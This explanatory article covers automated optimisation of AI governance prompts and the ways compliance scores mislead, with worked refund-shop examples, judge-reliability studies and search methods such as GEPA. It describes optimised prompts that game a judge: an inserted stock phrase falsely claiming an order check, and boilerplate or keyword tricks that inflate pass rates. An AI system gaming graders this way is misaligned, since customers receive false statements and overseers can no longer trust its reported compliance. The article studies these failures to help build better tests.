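# Automated optimisation of governance rules and prompts for AI systems, and how the scores can mislead

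## What is being optimised, and against what

Automated optimisation of governance prompts uses software to rewrite the rules that steer an AI system, keeping the versions that score best on a test of whether the system follows them. A governance prompt is a natural-language text that sets out what an AI system may, must and must not do, and how people or programs will check its work. *Structural Quality Gaps in Practitioner AI Governance Prompts* (Zietsman, 2026) reports that practitioners write these texts without a quality standard, deploy them without a verification step, and find the faults by watching the deployed system misbehave. A program can run the tests, look at the failures and try another wording many times in an evening. But it optimises the test score, which is only a proxy for the behaviour the rule-makers want.

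### Kinds of governance prompt

The most familiar kind is the system prompt, text that the operator of a chatbot or agent puts before every conversation to influence everything the model writes.

Coding agents, which are language models that read, edit and run software, often take their rules from a file called AGENTS.md in a project's repository. OpenAI released the format as an open specification in August 2025 and in December gave it to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund under the Linux Foundation. By then, according to OpenAI (2025), more than 60,000 open-source projects had adopted it. The format has no required fields. The sample files on its website, AGENTS.md, list commands for installing and testing the software, along with style rules such as "Single quotes, no semicolons". Where two files conflict, the agent follows the one nearest to the edited code, and an explicit instruction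 from the user overrides both. The maintainers advise treating the file as "living documentation". They also say that most coding agents will draft one on request, so models already write some of these rules even where nobody runs an optimiser.

Zietsman collected 34 of these files in April 2026 and had three language models score them for completeness. Some files held the rules themselves, others only pointed to a different document, and one pointed to a document that did not exist. The most common type listed commands and tools for the agent to use but did not define finished work or give criteria for good work. The sample is small and covers only public repositories, but the omission matters for optimisation because whoever builds the test must then define success.

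*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) introduced the word "constitution" to the field. The researchers, at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used about ten plain-language principles to train an assistant. First, a model answered a harmful request, criticised its answer against a randomly chosen principle, and rewrote it; the researchers then trained a model on the rewrites. In a second stage, a model compared pairs of answers using the same kind of principle, and its choices supplied the reward for further training. The finished assistant carried the principles in its weights, the numerical parameters that training adjusts, so it did not need them in a prompt. The researchers had chosen the principles by hand, in what they conceded was a "fairly ad hoc and iterative way", and optimisers now automate that kind of work.

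Anthropic still trains on a constitution, but the document is now a long explanation of intentions and reasons. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, put the January 2026 version at over 35,000 tokens (word fragments), more than ten times the length of the system prompt that Anthropic published for its model Opus 4.5. The older, narrower idea of a constitution is more useful for optimisation. In that sense, a constitution is a governance prompt that lists separate rules, each of which an editor can add, change or remove without touching the rest.

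The governance prompt usually works alongside checks, permissions and review steps around the model, and together they make up the governance scaffold. For example, the prompt might contain a rule against large refunds, while another part of the scaffold prevents the payment system from sending more than a fixed sum. Rewording the prompt cannot loosen that limit.

### The four parts of the loop

An optimisation loop consists of a text, a score, an optimiser and an acceptance gate. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026), an engineer's field report, gives a working example from months of running such loops over commercial contracts, compliance policies and code.

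The text being optimised is the current version of the governance prompt. The test program gives the model this prompt and a test case, such as a customer's message or a contract clause, and the model produces an answer.

The answers are then scored, using whatever else the grader needs. Some scoring is simple comparison. Wahi's system, for example, checks the model's yes-or-no verdict on a clause against a human reviewer's. Code cannot easily determine whether an explanation is sound, so that is left to a judge, a language model that grades answers or sometimes the rule text itself. The written criteria that a judge or a person grades by are called the rubric. In one of Zietsman's sample rubrics, for an agent that reviews code, a finding is critical if it introduces a bug and high if it reduces test coverage. These criteria leave a judge less room for interpretation than "provide high-quality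 feedback" would.

The number that the loop tries to raise is the compliance score, usually the share of cases in which the judge finds that the system followed the rules. For a text $p$ tried on $N$ cases,

$$\hat{J}(p) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i$$

where $v_i$ is 1 if the judge passes the answer to case $i$ and 0 if it does not. Target quality, $J(p)$, is what the rule-makers want from the system across all the cases it will meet. Nobody can read it off an instrument. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, a theoretical companion to the field report, treats it as an idealisation that people approximate with independently written tests or expert review, both of which have errors of their own.

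The optimiser takes the current text and, in most designs, the failed cases with their verdicts, and produces a candidate, which is a proposed new version of the text. Search methods differ considerably in how they generate candidates. In Wahi's loop, one model diagnoses the failures but may not suggest any wording, and another drafts a small patch from the diagnosis. Tuning cases are those whose results the optimiser may learn from. Careful builders also keep some held-out cases away from the optimiser, to see whether a gain carries over to cases that weren't used to produce the candidate. Wahi's largest test suite had 100 cases, 81 for tuning and 19 held out. The models that diagnose and draft never see the held-out cases, and the controlling program uses only the overall pass rate on them.

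The acceptance gate takes the candidate, its score and the results of any other checks, and returns yes or no. Wahi's gate has two steps. The program applies a patch only if a set of mechanical checks and a reviewing model both approve it. It then reruns the tuning cases and keeps the new text $p'$ only if $\hat{J}(p') \ge \hat{J}(p)$. An edit that leaves the score unchanged meets this condition, so the text can drift a long way without any measured improvement.

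An accepted candidate becomes the current text, and the loop starts again. The loop does not use $J$ directly. People draw on their knowledge of $J$ when they write the rubric and choose the cases, but after that the search uses only $\hat{J}$ unless a person or an extra check at the gate adds other evidence.

### Text, weights and choosing among answers

Rewriting the text is one of three common ways to act on a score. Another is training, which changes the model's weights. The third is best-of-n selection, in which the system draws several answers to the same request, scores them all and returns the highest-scoring one, without changing the weights or the text.

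A flaw in the score can affect answers by any of these routes. Suppose the scorer rewards length without properly checking correctness, as in a case from Wahi's comparison. Training makes the model wordier, selection keeps the wordiest answer in the batch, and a prompt optimiser adds an instruction to elaborate. When selection picks a bad answer, only one user receives it, although the flawed scorer is still there for the next request. An instruction that passes the gate stays in the prompt and affects every later case it applies to.

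An engineer can compare two versions of a text line by line to see exactly which sentences are new, and can restore the old version within minutes. That kind of comparison isn't possible with a few billion parameters. But an edit that is easy to read can still have effects that are hard to predict. As Wahi points out, a one-line instruction can change behaviour substantially while a long addition may do very little, so limiting the size of edits only roughly limits their effects.

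On 16 April 2026, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt of Claude Code, its coding agent, to curb wordy output. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*, the line limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words unless the task required more. InfoQ (2026) reported that weeks of internal testing had found no regressions. Anthropic later ran broader tests while investigating user complaints and found a 3% drop in quality. It wrote that the line had hurt coding "in combination with other prompt changes" and had affected three models, and it reverted the change on 20 April.

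The accounts of this incident describe no automated optimiser, and a 3% drop is modest, but the incident still illustrates the properties of text well. One sentence affected the work of three models at once, its harm depended on the sentences around it, and the tests used to approve it were too narrow to detect that harm. The repair was simply to delete the sentence. According to The Decoder, Anthropic has since said that every system prompt change will have to pass a broad suite of tests specific to each model, an acceptance gate that covers more than the earlier tests did.

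### An invented example: the refund assistant

The shop, the rules and all the figures in this example are invented. An online shop runs an assistant that handles refund requests and can look up orders in the shop's records. Its system prompt contains four rules:

1. Give refunds only within 30 days.
2. Look up the order in the records before promising a refund.
3. Pass any refund above £200 to a member of staff.
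4. When refusing a refund, give the customer the reason.

The shop tests the assistant on 40 conversations, called the tuning cases. A judge checks each transcript against a rubric that restates the four rules and specifies that the 30 days run from delivery. A conversation passes only if the assistant kept every rule that applied. Of the 40 conversations, 28 pass, so the compliance score is 70%.

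The 12 failures fall into two groups. Six customers had late parcels, and the assistant wrongly refused them refunds because it counted from the date of purchase. In the other six conversations, the assistant promised a refund without looking up the order. The judge had only the transcript, and failed these replies because nothing in them indicated a check. Staff who also had the log of look-ups reviewed the same 40 conversations and agreed with every verdict.

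The optimiser proposes two candidates, each with one edit to the original text. One of these, the delivery-date edit, changes rule 1 to "Give refunds only within 30 days of the delivery date in the order record". The six customers with late parcels then get their refunds, and the score rises to 34 of 40.

The stock-phrase edit adds a sentence to rule 2: "Begin every reply with: I have checked your order in our records." The assistant then begins every reply that way, but looks up orders only as often as before. Because the replies now state that a check took place, the judge passes the six conversations it used to fail, and the score again rises to 34 of 40.

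| Version of the prompt | Passed by the judge | Passed by staff with the log |
|---|---|---|
| Original four rules | 28 of 40 (70%) | 28 of 40 (70%) |
| Delivery-date edit | 34 of 40 (85%) | 34 of 40 (85%) |
| Stock-phrase edit | 34 of 40 (85%) | 28 of 40 (70%) |

A gate based only on the compliance score cannot distinguish these edits. Testing on held-out conversations would not separate them either if the same judge graded them, since it would accept the same phrase there too. A count of broken rules makes the stock-phrase edit look better than it is, because six customers now read a false statement about their order.

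The stock-phrase edit is based on a real case in which one of Wahi's optimisers rewrote a prompt so that every explanation opened with boilerplate full of the judge's preferred vocabulary. The judge then accepted 80.0% of explanations, up from 23.1%, while the system's precision at finding actual defects did not change. These figures come from single runs of one engineer's own systems, on test suites of 9 to 100 cases. However, repeated runs of an unchanged suite typically differed by at most one case, which is too little to produce a 57-point jump.

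Economists knew this pattern long before language models were used as graders. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it to control something. *A Select Bibliography of Published Research by the Reserve Bank of Australia* lists his paper on British monetary policy, written for a conference in Sydney in July 1975, as the first reference to the law. In the refund shop, the regularity was that a reply that mentioned a check usually followed a check. It held until the optimiser added the mention to the rules.

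## How compliance is scored, and what the scores leave out

The refund shop's judge missed a false claim because it did not have the log of look-ups. A scorer's input limits what it can detect, and the people who build compliance tests can choose that input. They can grade the rule text without running the system, run the system and check its actions with code, or have a judge read what the system wrote, whether that is an answer to a customer or the reasons for a decision.

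### Grading the rule text

Text grading needs no test cases, and a prompt's author can do it before anyone deploys the system. Zietsman had his 34 AGENTS.md files graded this way on five principles. A file got 0 for a principle it did not address, 0.5 for one it only implied, and 1 for one it addressed so clearly that two agents reading the file would agree on what it required.

| Principle | What full marks require | Mean score |
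|---|---|---|
| Quality gate | An instruction to verify the work before returning it, and to leave evidence of having done so | 0.70 |
| Scope boundary | A statement of what the agent must not do, and how to respond if asked to do it | 0.60 |
| Assessment rubric | Quality criteria that the agent can apply to its own output | 0.60 |
| Success definition | An explicit test of when the task is finished | 0.57 |
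| Data classification | Different handling for different kinds of material, such as verified facts and inferences | 0.34 |

(The "quality gate" here is a sentence in the prompt. It has nothing to do with the acceptance gate of an optimisation loop.)

The mean total across the three model graders was 2.81 out of 5. Of the 102 file-grader pairs, 38 fell below 2.5, which is the 37% that Zietsman reports as structurally incomplete. In his conclusion, he gives this as 37% of files, which is a different claim. The threshold is also inconsistent, at 3.0 in the scoring protocol and 2.5 in the results. The difference matters because two of the three graders had a median total of exactly 2.5, so at 3.0 at least half of their totals would count as incomplete.

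The graders also differed in how high they scored, with Claude Opus 4.6 giving a mean of 2.24, OpenAI's Codex 2.51 and Google's Gemini 3.68. Zietsman does not regard this as a threat to validity, since all three rated data classification the weakest principle and described the same common type of file. That is a fair defence for comparing principles, but not for optimising the total score, because replacing Claude with Gemini would raise the average by 1.44 points even if the files stayed the same.

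Zietsman wrote the highest-scoring file, which had a mean of 4.67. He discloses this and says the graders did not know who had written it, but one would still expect this result when the person who devised the criteria also writes the file. The study did not test whether agents behave better under high-scoring files, and Zietsman claims only structural completeness. He accepts that a file could satisfy all five principles and still lead to harmful output if its content were wrong, and that a complete file can go out of date.

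Text grading does catch real faults. Files that only pointed to another document scored 0 on their own and between 2.0 and 3.5 once Zietsman followed the link, so an agent that reads only AGENTS.md would miss rules that do exist. He proposes automating the check, largely by matching patterns in the prompt. Such a score would be easy to raise. Suppose the refund shop replaced its four rules with this invented file:

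1. Your task is complete when you have sent a reply that addresses the customer's message.
2. A reply is Good if it is accurate and polite, Fair if it is only one of these, and Poor if it is neither.
3. Do not act outside your role. If a customer asks you to, decline and explain what your role is.
4. Treat verified facts differently from inferences, and handle each with appropriate care.
5. Before sending, confirm that the reply meets the criteria above, and write "Confirmed" in the log.

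The five sentences follow the form of Zietsman's examples of full marks: a completion test, a graded scale, a prohibition with a fallback, two classes of data and a verification step that leaves evidence. But they omit the 30 days, the order records and the £200 limit, so an assistant could refund everyone who asked and still obey all five rules. A strict grader might give each rule only half marks, because two agents could disagree about "appropriate care". The total would then be 2.5, which still clears the threshold used in the results.

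### Checking actions with code

A code check reads the record of what the system did, such as which tools it called, in what order, and what changed in the database. For the refund shop, a program could compare each refund with the delivery date, check that the system looked up the order first, and flag any refund above £200 that no member of staff approved. The stock phrase would not affect the result of any of these checks. The rule about giving a reason for refusals is harder to check, because a program cannot easily tell whether a sentence gives a reason.

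In *PROBE*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) found the same divide when they built a simulated flight-booking assistant with 20 policies. They wrote 16 as fixed checks on tool calls, replies and database entries. The other four required judgement, including the rule that the customer must explicitly confirm before the assistant changes a booking. Code can check that the customer sent a message first, but not that the message agreed to the change. The researchers chose the policies themselves, so 16 out of 20 is not an estimate of the share that code could check in an ordinary rulebook.

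Code checks also detect different things depending on which part of the record they use. Many benchmarks compare only the final state of the database with a stored correct answer. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, moves away from this because a check on the final state ignores how the agent got there. Such a check can miss violations. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, cites a study of tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers under a written policy. On its airline tasks, 8 to 17% of the calls that changed data broke the policy even though the final state was correct.

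Im used the same benchmark to compare several scorers on 2,160 episodes, each covering one customer request from start to finish. One scorer was a very small program whose only inputs were whether the task called for a change to the database and whether a change took place. Two annotators labelled 120 of the episodes. The program caught all 11 labelled episodes in which the agent had made a change it should have refused, such as cancelling a reservation that did not qualify.

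The program did less well on the wider question of whether the agent had made the right change at the right time. The annotators found fault with 53 episodes on this count, and the program missed 29 of them. In 25 of those 29, a change was due and the agent made one, but got its content or timing wrong. The program also needs someone to specify for each task whether a change should happen. Other code checks are similarly limited, since they cover only what someone thought to write down.

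The record itself can be faulty. In some of Im's runs, a second model had to approve each change from a digest that cut every message to 800 characters. One order's status began at character 950, so the digest left it out. The second model rejected a legitimate change to that order five times, mostly saying that nothing in the conversation confirmed the status.

### Grading the stated reasons

Some rules govern how an AI system explains its decisions. When a bank's system defers a case to a human reviewer, the reviewer needs to know what is missing and what would settle the case. In *Mechanical Enforcement for LLM Governance*, de la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González (2026), from the AI lab of the Spanish bank Santander, tried to measure whether deferrals contain this information. They generated 300 synthetic banking cases and had the model Llama 3.1 70B approve, conditionally approve, escalate,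 defer or decline each one, with reasons.

The researchers used five metrics to compare text-only rules, where the model had only a written policy to follow, with what they call mechanical enforcement, where code took over part of the work. Lower scores are better for the deadlock, framing and entropy measures, and higher scores are better for the other two.

| Metric | What it measures | Text-only rules | Mechanical enforcement |
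|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmetic deadlock rate | Share of deferrals that score below 0.3 for specificity or for explanation | 0.273 | 0.074 |
| Deferral information utilisation | Average information content of deferrals, combining specificity, explanation and what would resolve the case | 0.298 | 0.766 |
| Framing success rate | Share of decisions that change when the same facts come in reverse order and softer language | 0.333 | 0.260 |
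| Failure visibility score | Share of cases that the system newly defers or escalates after the researchers remove most of their information | 0.350 | 0.550 |
| Entropy sensitivity differential | Average of three rates over repeated runs with different random seeds: changed decisions, seeds appearing in the answer, and failures to fix the seed in advance | 0.057 | 0.070 |

The best-known figure is likely to be the 0.273, which the researchers describe as 27% of deferrals carrying no decision-relevant information. Neither people nor a judge made that assessment. A program scored each deferral against a list of words and features. For specificity, $s$, it gives 0.20 for naming a regulatory flag from the case, 0.15 for mentioning risk and 0.10 for including a number. For explanation, $e$, it gives 0.15 for a connective such as "due to" and 0.10 for a word such as "would". A third list, $b$,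 covers what would resolve the case. The information content of one deferral is the geometric mean

$$(s \cdot e \cdot b)^{1/3}$$

so a zero on any of the lists brings the whole score to zero.

One deferral from the experiment began, "The case requires further review due to the complexity of the situation." It mentioned risk factors and additional information without naming any. The program gave it 0.25 for specificity, 0.45 for explanation and 0.20 for resolution, so its information content was 0.28. The deferral counted as vacuous because its specificity was below the 0.3 floor, which seems right. But the specificity list also gives 0.10 for the word "specifically", so adding that one word would raise the specificity score to 0.35 and take the deferral out of the vacuous group without telling the reviewer anything more. The researchers did not optimise a prompt against this list, but it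 would be easy to exploit.

The 27% also rests on very few deferrals, which the paper gives as the reason for the wide uncertainty. A rate of 0.273 is what 3 out of 11 would give. The difference between the two regimes was statistically significant only in the stress test that removed information from the cases, not at baseline (adjusted p = 0.162). The figure is better read as evidence that such deferrals occur than as a rate to expect from a bank's system.

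Mechanical enforcement made several changes at once. Code used fixed thresholds to decide 32.7% of the cases. For example, it declined any case with a sanctions flag and a risk score above 0.9, and deferred any case whose file was less than 15% complete. It also rejected very short or repetitive arguments, listed the possible decisions before the model scored them, and fixed the random seed in advance. Accuracy rose from 42% to 91%, and the share of vacuous deferrals fell by 73%.

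Little of that improvement came from the model's own writing. When code defers a case, it fills in a template with the exact values and thresholds, and the researchers gave all such deferrals perfect marks by convention. About 41% of the deferrals the model still wrote were vacuous, no better than under text-only rules. The researchers acknowledge this and attribute the gain to taking clear-cut decisions away from the model. The accuracy measure gave code a similar advantage, because the correct answers also came from fixed rules about risk scores, flags and completeness.

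The stress test that removed information gave the most useful result. Under mechanical enforcement, the information score rose to 0.852 while accuracy fell to 39%. Part of the rise is probably due to the template, which gets perfect marks and is triggered more often by incomplete files. Even so, a system can give well-formed reasons for decisions that are mostly wrong, and testing only the reasons or only the decisions would not reveal this mismatch.

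None of the five metrics directly tests whether the stated reason produced the decision. The framing result gives some reason to doubt that it did, because a third of the text-only decisions changed when the case was reworded but its numbers stayed the same. The wording therefore influenced outcomes that the model was supposed to justify from the facts.

### How reliable judges are

A judge can assess whether a refusal gives a reason or whether a customer's reply amounts to consent. Builders usually measure its accuracy by counting how often its verdicts match human labels, but that count is misleading when most cases comply. In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026), a committee of three recent models (Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3) checked 30 agent runs from one benchmark for policy violations and agreed with the human verdict on 24. People had found five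 violations, and the committee found only one of those. Approving all 30 runs would have matched the human verdict on 25.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side reports a violation. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For the committee, $p_o$ is 0.80 and $p_e$ is about 0.77, so kappa is only 0.14. The two human annotators had a kappa of 0.52 with each other before they resolved their disagreements.

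*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), a preprint, measured the same effect across 21 judges and about 541,000 judgements. On MT-Bench, a set of paired chatbot answers with human preferences, 85% raw agreement corresponded to a kappa of about 0.48. The gap may be partly an artefact, because the raw figure leaves out pairs that people called a tie. With the one-in-three chance level that the paper assumes, 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78.

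A judge can also be consistent but wrong. Im's main judge, GPT-4.1-mini, read the conversation and the log of tool calls, so it had evidence that the refund shop's judge lacked. When it graded the same episode twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time. It agreed with the benchmark's final-state check on only 56.2% of episodes, and it passed 929 of the 1,007 episodes that the check failed. The human labels showed that its errors were mostly too lenient. Im then gave judges the full transcripts of the 120 labelled episodes, with and without the policy document, and compared the judges with the two code checks.

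| Scorer | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Fully correct episodes failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|
| Final-state check | 0 | 9 |
| Two-input program | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, no policy | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, with policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | 0 | 40 |

The policy document made almost no difference to the weaker judge, but it made the stronger one so strict that it failed most of the correct episodes. When judging whether the agent had complied with the policy, the final-state check, the two-input program and GPT-4.1-mini (with or without the document) each agreed with the human annotators on an estimated 60% to 67% of episodes. Answering "compliant" every time would have scored 69%. Agreement between the annotators was also low, with a kappa of 0.31 even after they met to align their criteria. The sample is small, and the annotators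 were Im and a colleague, so the ranking of scorers matters more than the exact figures.

Judges do much better on narrow questions. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), people and a judge decided whether a response showed one named violation. The judge's kappa with people was 0.71, close to the 0.76 between people. In *PRBench* (2025), experts and judges marked whether an answer met each criterion of an expert rubric. Agreement with the experts was about 0.60 for the two best judges, compared with 0.59 between experts. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) reports strong agreement on specific checks of coding agents, such as whether they left their environment intact, but weak results on instruction following, where the judge has to track every action through a long log. Splitting a broad rule into narrow questions should therefore make the verdicts more reliable, though the score then leaves out anything those questions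 don't cover.

Long documents of principles leave more to interpretation. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), three models judged 5,000 responses against OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published description of how its models should behave. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% as problematic, while OpenAI's o3 flagged 35.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5%. The same responses would get a compliance score of about 52% or 64%, depending on the judge. Most of the disagreements examined came from different readings of the principles rather than from a judge missing something. Human raters also disagreed when they applied the same document in *SpecEval* (2025), and they agreed with the model judges at least as well as with one another.

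Models have had mixed results when grading expert work. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), a model's grades for answers to a Polish legal qualifying exam differed substantially from the examiners'. Im also cites a peer-reviewed study in *Software Quality Journal* that found only moderate consistency among judges of code quality and concluded that they are not interchangeable.

Judges also make errors unrelated to the rules, such as position bias, the tendency to favour an answer because it comes first or second. Norman and colleagues report that in earlier peer-reviewed studies, swapping the order of the answers changed 25% to 50% of verdicts. Current models vary widely. In the preprint's own tests, the share of wins for the first position differed from one half by 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and by 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, a small open model whose verdicts were also among the most repeatable. Position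 bias matters when a judge compares a candidate's answers with those of the current prompt, but not when it grades one transcript at a time.

Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict in any of their 21 judges, but *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) found a strong length bias in some models. It tested five judges on pairs in which one answer was a padded version of the other, nearly three times as long. Each judge's score was the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one, so an unbiased judge would score 0. Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44 and Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40, while Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured the shorter answers, at −0.12. The Llama and Gemini models were both among the judges that showed almost no length effect on MT-Bench. Real answers differ in many ways besides length, which can hide a bias towards padding. The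 padded pairs are the better guide for optimisation, because an instruction to elaborate produces padded text.

Formatting had the largest effect in Soumik's tests. Four of the five judges strongly preferred Markdown (the markup that produces headings and bullet points) to plain prose with the same content, with scores from +0.40 to +0.76 on the same scale. The fifth, GPT-4o, was close to neutral at +0.10. Two people who compared 30 of the pairs chose Markdown 57% of the time on average, while the four judges that strongly preferred it chose it 73% to 97% of the time, so readability alone is unlikely to explain the preference. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) notes that the size of the effect varies with the length of the text the formatting is attached to. Soumik's judges chose between two answers, so his figures do not show how much formatting would sway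 a pass-or-fail verdict on a single transcript. A builder can test that by giving the judge the same transcript with and without the bullet points.

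## How search methods rewrite a prompt

Search methods differ mainly in how they turn failed cases into new wording and in which wordings they keep. Underneath, most of them run the same loop on the current prompt $p$:

```
best = compliance score of p on the tuning cases
repeat until the budget runs out:
    run the system with p on the tuning cases
    collect the failed cases and the judge's comments
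    ask a language model for a revised prompt p'
    new = compliance score of p' on the tuning cases
    if new > best:
        p = p'
        best = new
return p
```

Running and grading the cases takes most of the computation. Researchers measure it in rollouts, where one rollout is one run of the system on one case, including the grading. Scoring one candidate in the refund shop takes 40 rollouts, so trying 100 candidates would take 4,000.

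Many versions divide the tuning cases into feedback cases, which the optimiser reads, and selection cases, which are used only for scoring. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) split between 100 and 300 examples in half this way. The optimiser read the failures from the feedback half and wrote several revised prompts, and a program then picked the revision that did best on the selection half. Both kinds of case influence which prompt is chosen, so neither can serve as held-out cases afterwards.

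### From APE to MIPROv2

Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE), from 2022, had a language model guess the instruction behind a set of example inputs and correct outputs, then kept the guesses that scored highest. In ProTeGi, from 2023, a model criticises the prompt based on the examples it got wrong, then edits the prompt accordingly, according to *What Should the Reflector See?* (2026). ProTeGi's developers called this criticism a "textual gradient", after the gradients used to adjust a model's weights in training. TextGrad (2024) extended the idea to systems with several components, passing feedback from the final result back to each prompt that contributed to it.

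OPRO, introduced in *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2023), gave the optimiser a list of earlier prompts with their scores and asked for a better one. Its prompts beat human-written ones on a set of school maths problems and a collection of hard reasoning tasks, sometimes by more than 50%. Giving the optimiser selected failed cases as well made little difference, and the researchers concluded that the model could not work out from them what had gone wrong, an ability that later methods depend on.

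DSPy is a programming framework for systems that call a language model several times, and its optimisers tune all the prompts in such a system together. One of them, MIPROv2 (2024), searches over instructions and worked examples at the same time. It drafts instructions from summaries of the task and the data, then uses Bayesian optimisation, a statistical method that uses earlier results to choose which combination to try next. *HERO* (2026) ran it with 18 instructions and 18 sets of examples. That gives 324 combinations, too many to score each in full.

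APE, OPRO and MIPROv2 need only a number from the scorer, and they treat a higher-scoring prompt as better. ProTeGi and TextGrad also use an explanation of each failure, so a mistaken explanation can end up in the rules even when the verdict was right.

### How GEPA works

*GEPA* (Genetic-Pareto), by Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), combines written feedback with a search that maintains many candidate prompts at once. It appeared at ICLR in 2026, and papers on newer optimisers commonly compare their methods with it. *SPLICE* (2026), for example, lists it as the strongest published baseline on four of its seven benchmarks.

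GEPA keeps a pool of candidates, which at the start contains only the original prompt. Each round goes as follows:

1. GEPA picks one candidate from the pool as the parent.
2. It runs the parent on a few feedback cases, three by default, and records the full transcript, including the model's reasoning and tool calls.
3. A feedback function returns a score for each case, along with any text the grader produced, such as a compiler error or the rubric criteria that the answer failed.
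4. A language model reads the prompt, transcripts, scores and feedback, works out what went wrong, and writes a new version of the prompt. If the system has several prompts, GEPA revises them in turn.
5. GEPA runs the new version on the same few cases. If the average score has not improved, it discards the candidate. Otherwise it adds the candidate to the pool and scores it on all the selection cases.

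When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the candidate with the highest average on the selection cases. The small test in step 5 saves many rollouts. If all 40 conversations in the refund shop were selection cases, GEPA could reject a poor candidate after only six rollouts, three with the parent and three with the new version.

The resulting prompts can be far more detailed than the originals. One system in the paper answers questions that need facts from several documents. Its original prompt for writing the second search query was a single line naming the inputs and the output, while GEPA's version was about a page long. The new prompt instructed the model to target the missing information in the second query, because the first search usually finds documents about only one of the things in the question. For example, if the first document gives the population of a small parish but the question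 is about the wider region, the second query should name the region.

Detailed feedback is useful only if it identifies the actual fault. Suppose the refund shop's judge comments that a reply "does not state that the order was checked". A model that follows this comment literally will add the stock phrase. If a program with access to the log instead reported that "no look-up took place", the model would have a reason to change what the assistant does.

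### Choosing a parent by hand

The choice of parent in step 1 is where the "Pareto" in the name comes from. In economics and engineering, an option is Pareto-optimal if no other option is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. GEPA treats each selection case as a separate respect. Suppose the refund shop has three candidates and four selection cases, with these invented results:

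| Candidate | Late parcel | £250 refund | Refusal with reason | Order look-up | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

GEPA first finds the best score on each case and lists the candidates that reached it. A and C tie for the best score on the late parcel and the £250 refund, A alone scores best on the refusal, and B alone scores best on the look-up. All three candidates pass this step because each has the best score on at least one case.

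Next, GEPA removes any candidate that another one dominates. It removes C because C never does better than A and does worse on the refusal. It keeps B because B does better than A on the look-up case, which A fails.

GEPA then picks the parent at random, with each remaining candidate's probability proportional to the number of cases it leads. A leads three and B leads one, so A has a 3/4 chance of being picked and B has a 1/4 chance.

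A search that always revised the highest-scoring candidate would choose A every time. A beam search keeps a fixed number of top scorers. If that number were two, it would keep A and C and drop B, the only prompt that passed the look-up case. GEPA keeps B despite its low average because its wording may contain something that a later candidate can use.

In Agrawal and colleagues' tests on four benchmarks with Qwen3 8B, this rule raised the average score by 12.4 points. Always revising the best candidate raised it by 6.1, and beam search by 5.1.

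The rule relies heavily on individual verdicts. If B passed the look-up case only because it contains the stock phrase, GEPA still keeps it in the pool. One wrong verdict among 40 barely changes a candidate's average, but it can make that candidate the sole leader on a case. B's average of 0.25 is too low to win the final selection, but its descendants might win, and they could inherit the phrase.

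In systems with several prompts, GEPA can also merge two candidates that share an ancestor, taking the better version of each prompt from the two lines of descent. Merging raised the average score over six benchmarks from 65.2 to 66.4 with GPT-4.1 Mini, but lowered it from 54.9 to 52.4 with Qwen3 8B, whose score on IFBench fell well below that of the original prompts. Agrawal and colleagues suspect that they merged at the wrong time for Qwen3 8B. As *When Does GEPA Merge Help?* (2026) points out, they left open when to use merging, and the GEPA package turns it off by default.

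### GEPA against reinforcement learning and MIPROv2

The February 2026 version of the paper compares the methods on six benchmarks that cover answering questions that require several documents, fact-checking, mathematics, following instructions and protecting private information. The table gives the average scores.

| Method | Qwen3 8B | GPT-4.1 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompts | 45.2 | 53.0 |
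| GRPO | 48.9 | not run |
| MIPROv2 | 47.8 | 58.7 |
| TextGrad | not run | 59.1 |
| GEPA | 54.9 | 65.2 |

GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning, which trains the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. GEPA scored 6 points higher on average and did better on five of the six benchmarks. The exception was AIME-2025, a mathematics competition, where GRPO scored 38% and GEPA 32%. That benchmark has only 30 problems, so the difference is about two problems.

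The paper's best-known claim is that GEPA needs up to 35 times fewer rollouts than GRPO. This figure counts only the rollouts up to the point where GEPA found its best prompt, which on IFBench was 678 against GRPO's 24,000. The whole GEPA run on that benchmark used 3,593. Across the six benchmarks, GEPA's full budget averaged 3,936 rollouts, about a sixth of GRPO's. That is still a large reduction, but anyone planning a run has to allow for the full budget, since nobody knows in advance which rollout will produce the best prompt.

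GEPA outscored MIPROv2 on all six benchmarks with both models, by about 7 points on average. Its prompts were up to 9.2 times shorter, mainly because MIPROv2 fills prompts with worked examples.

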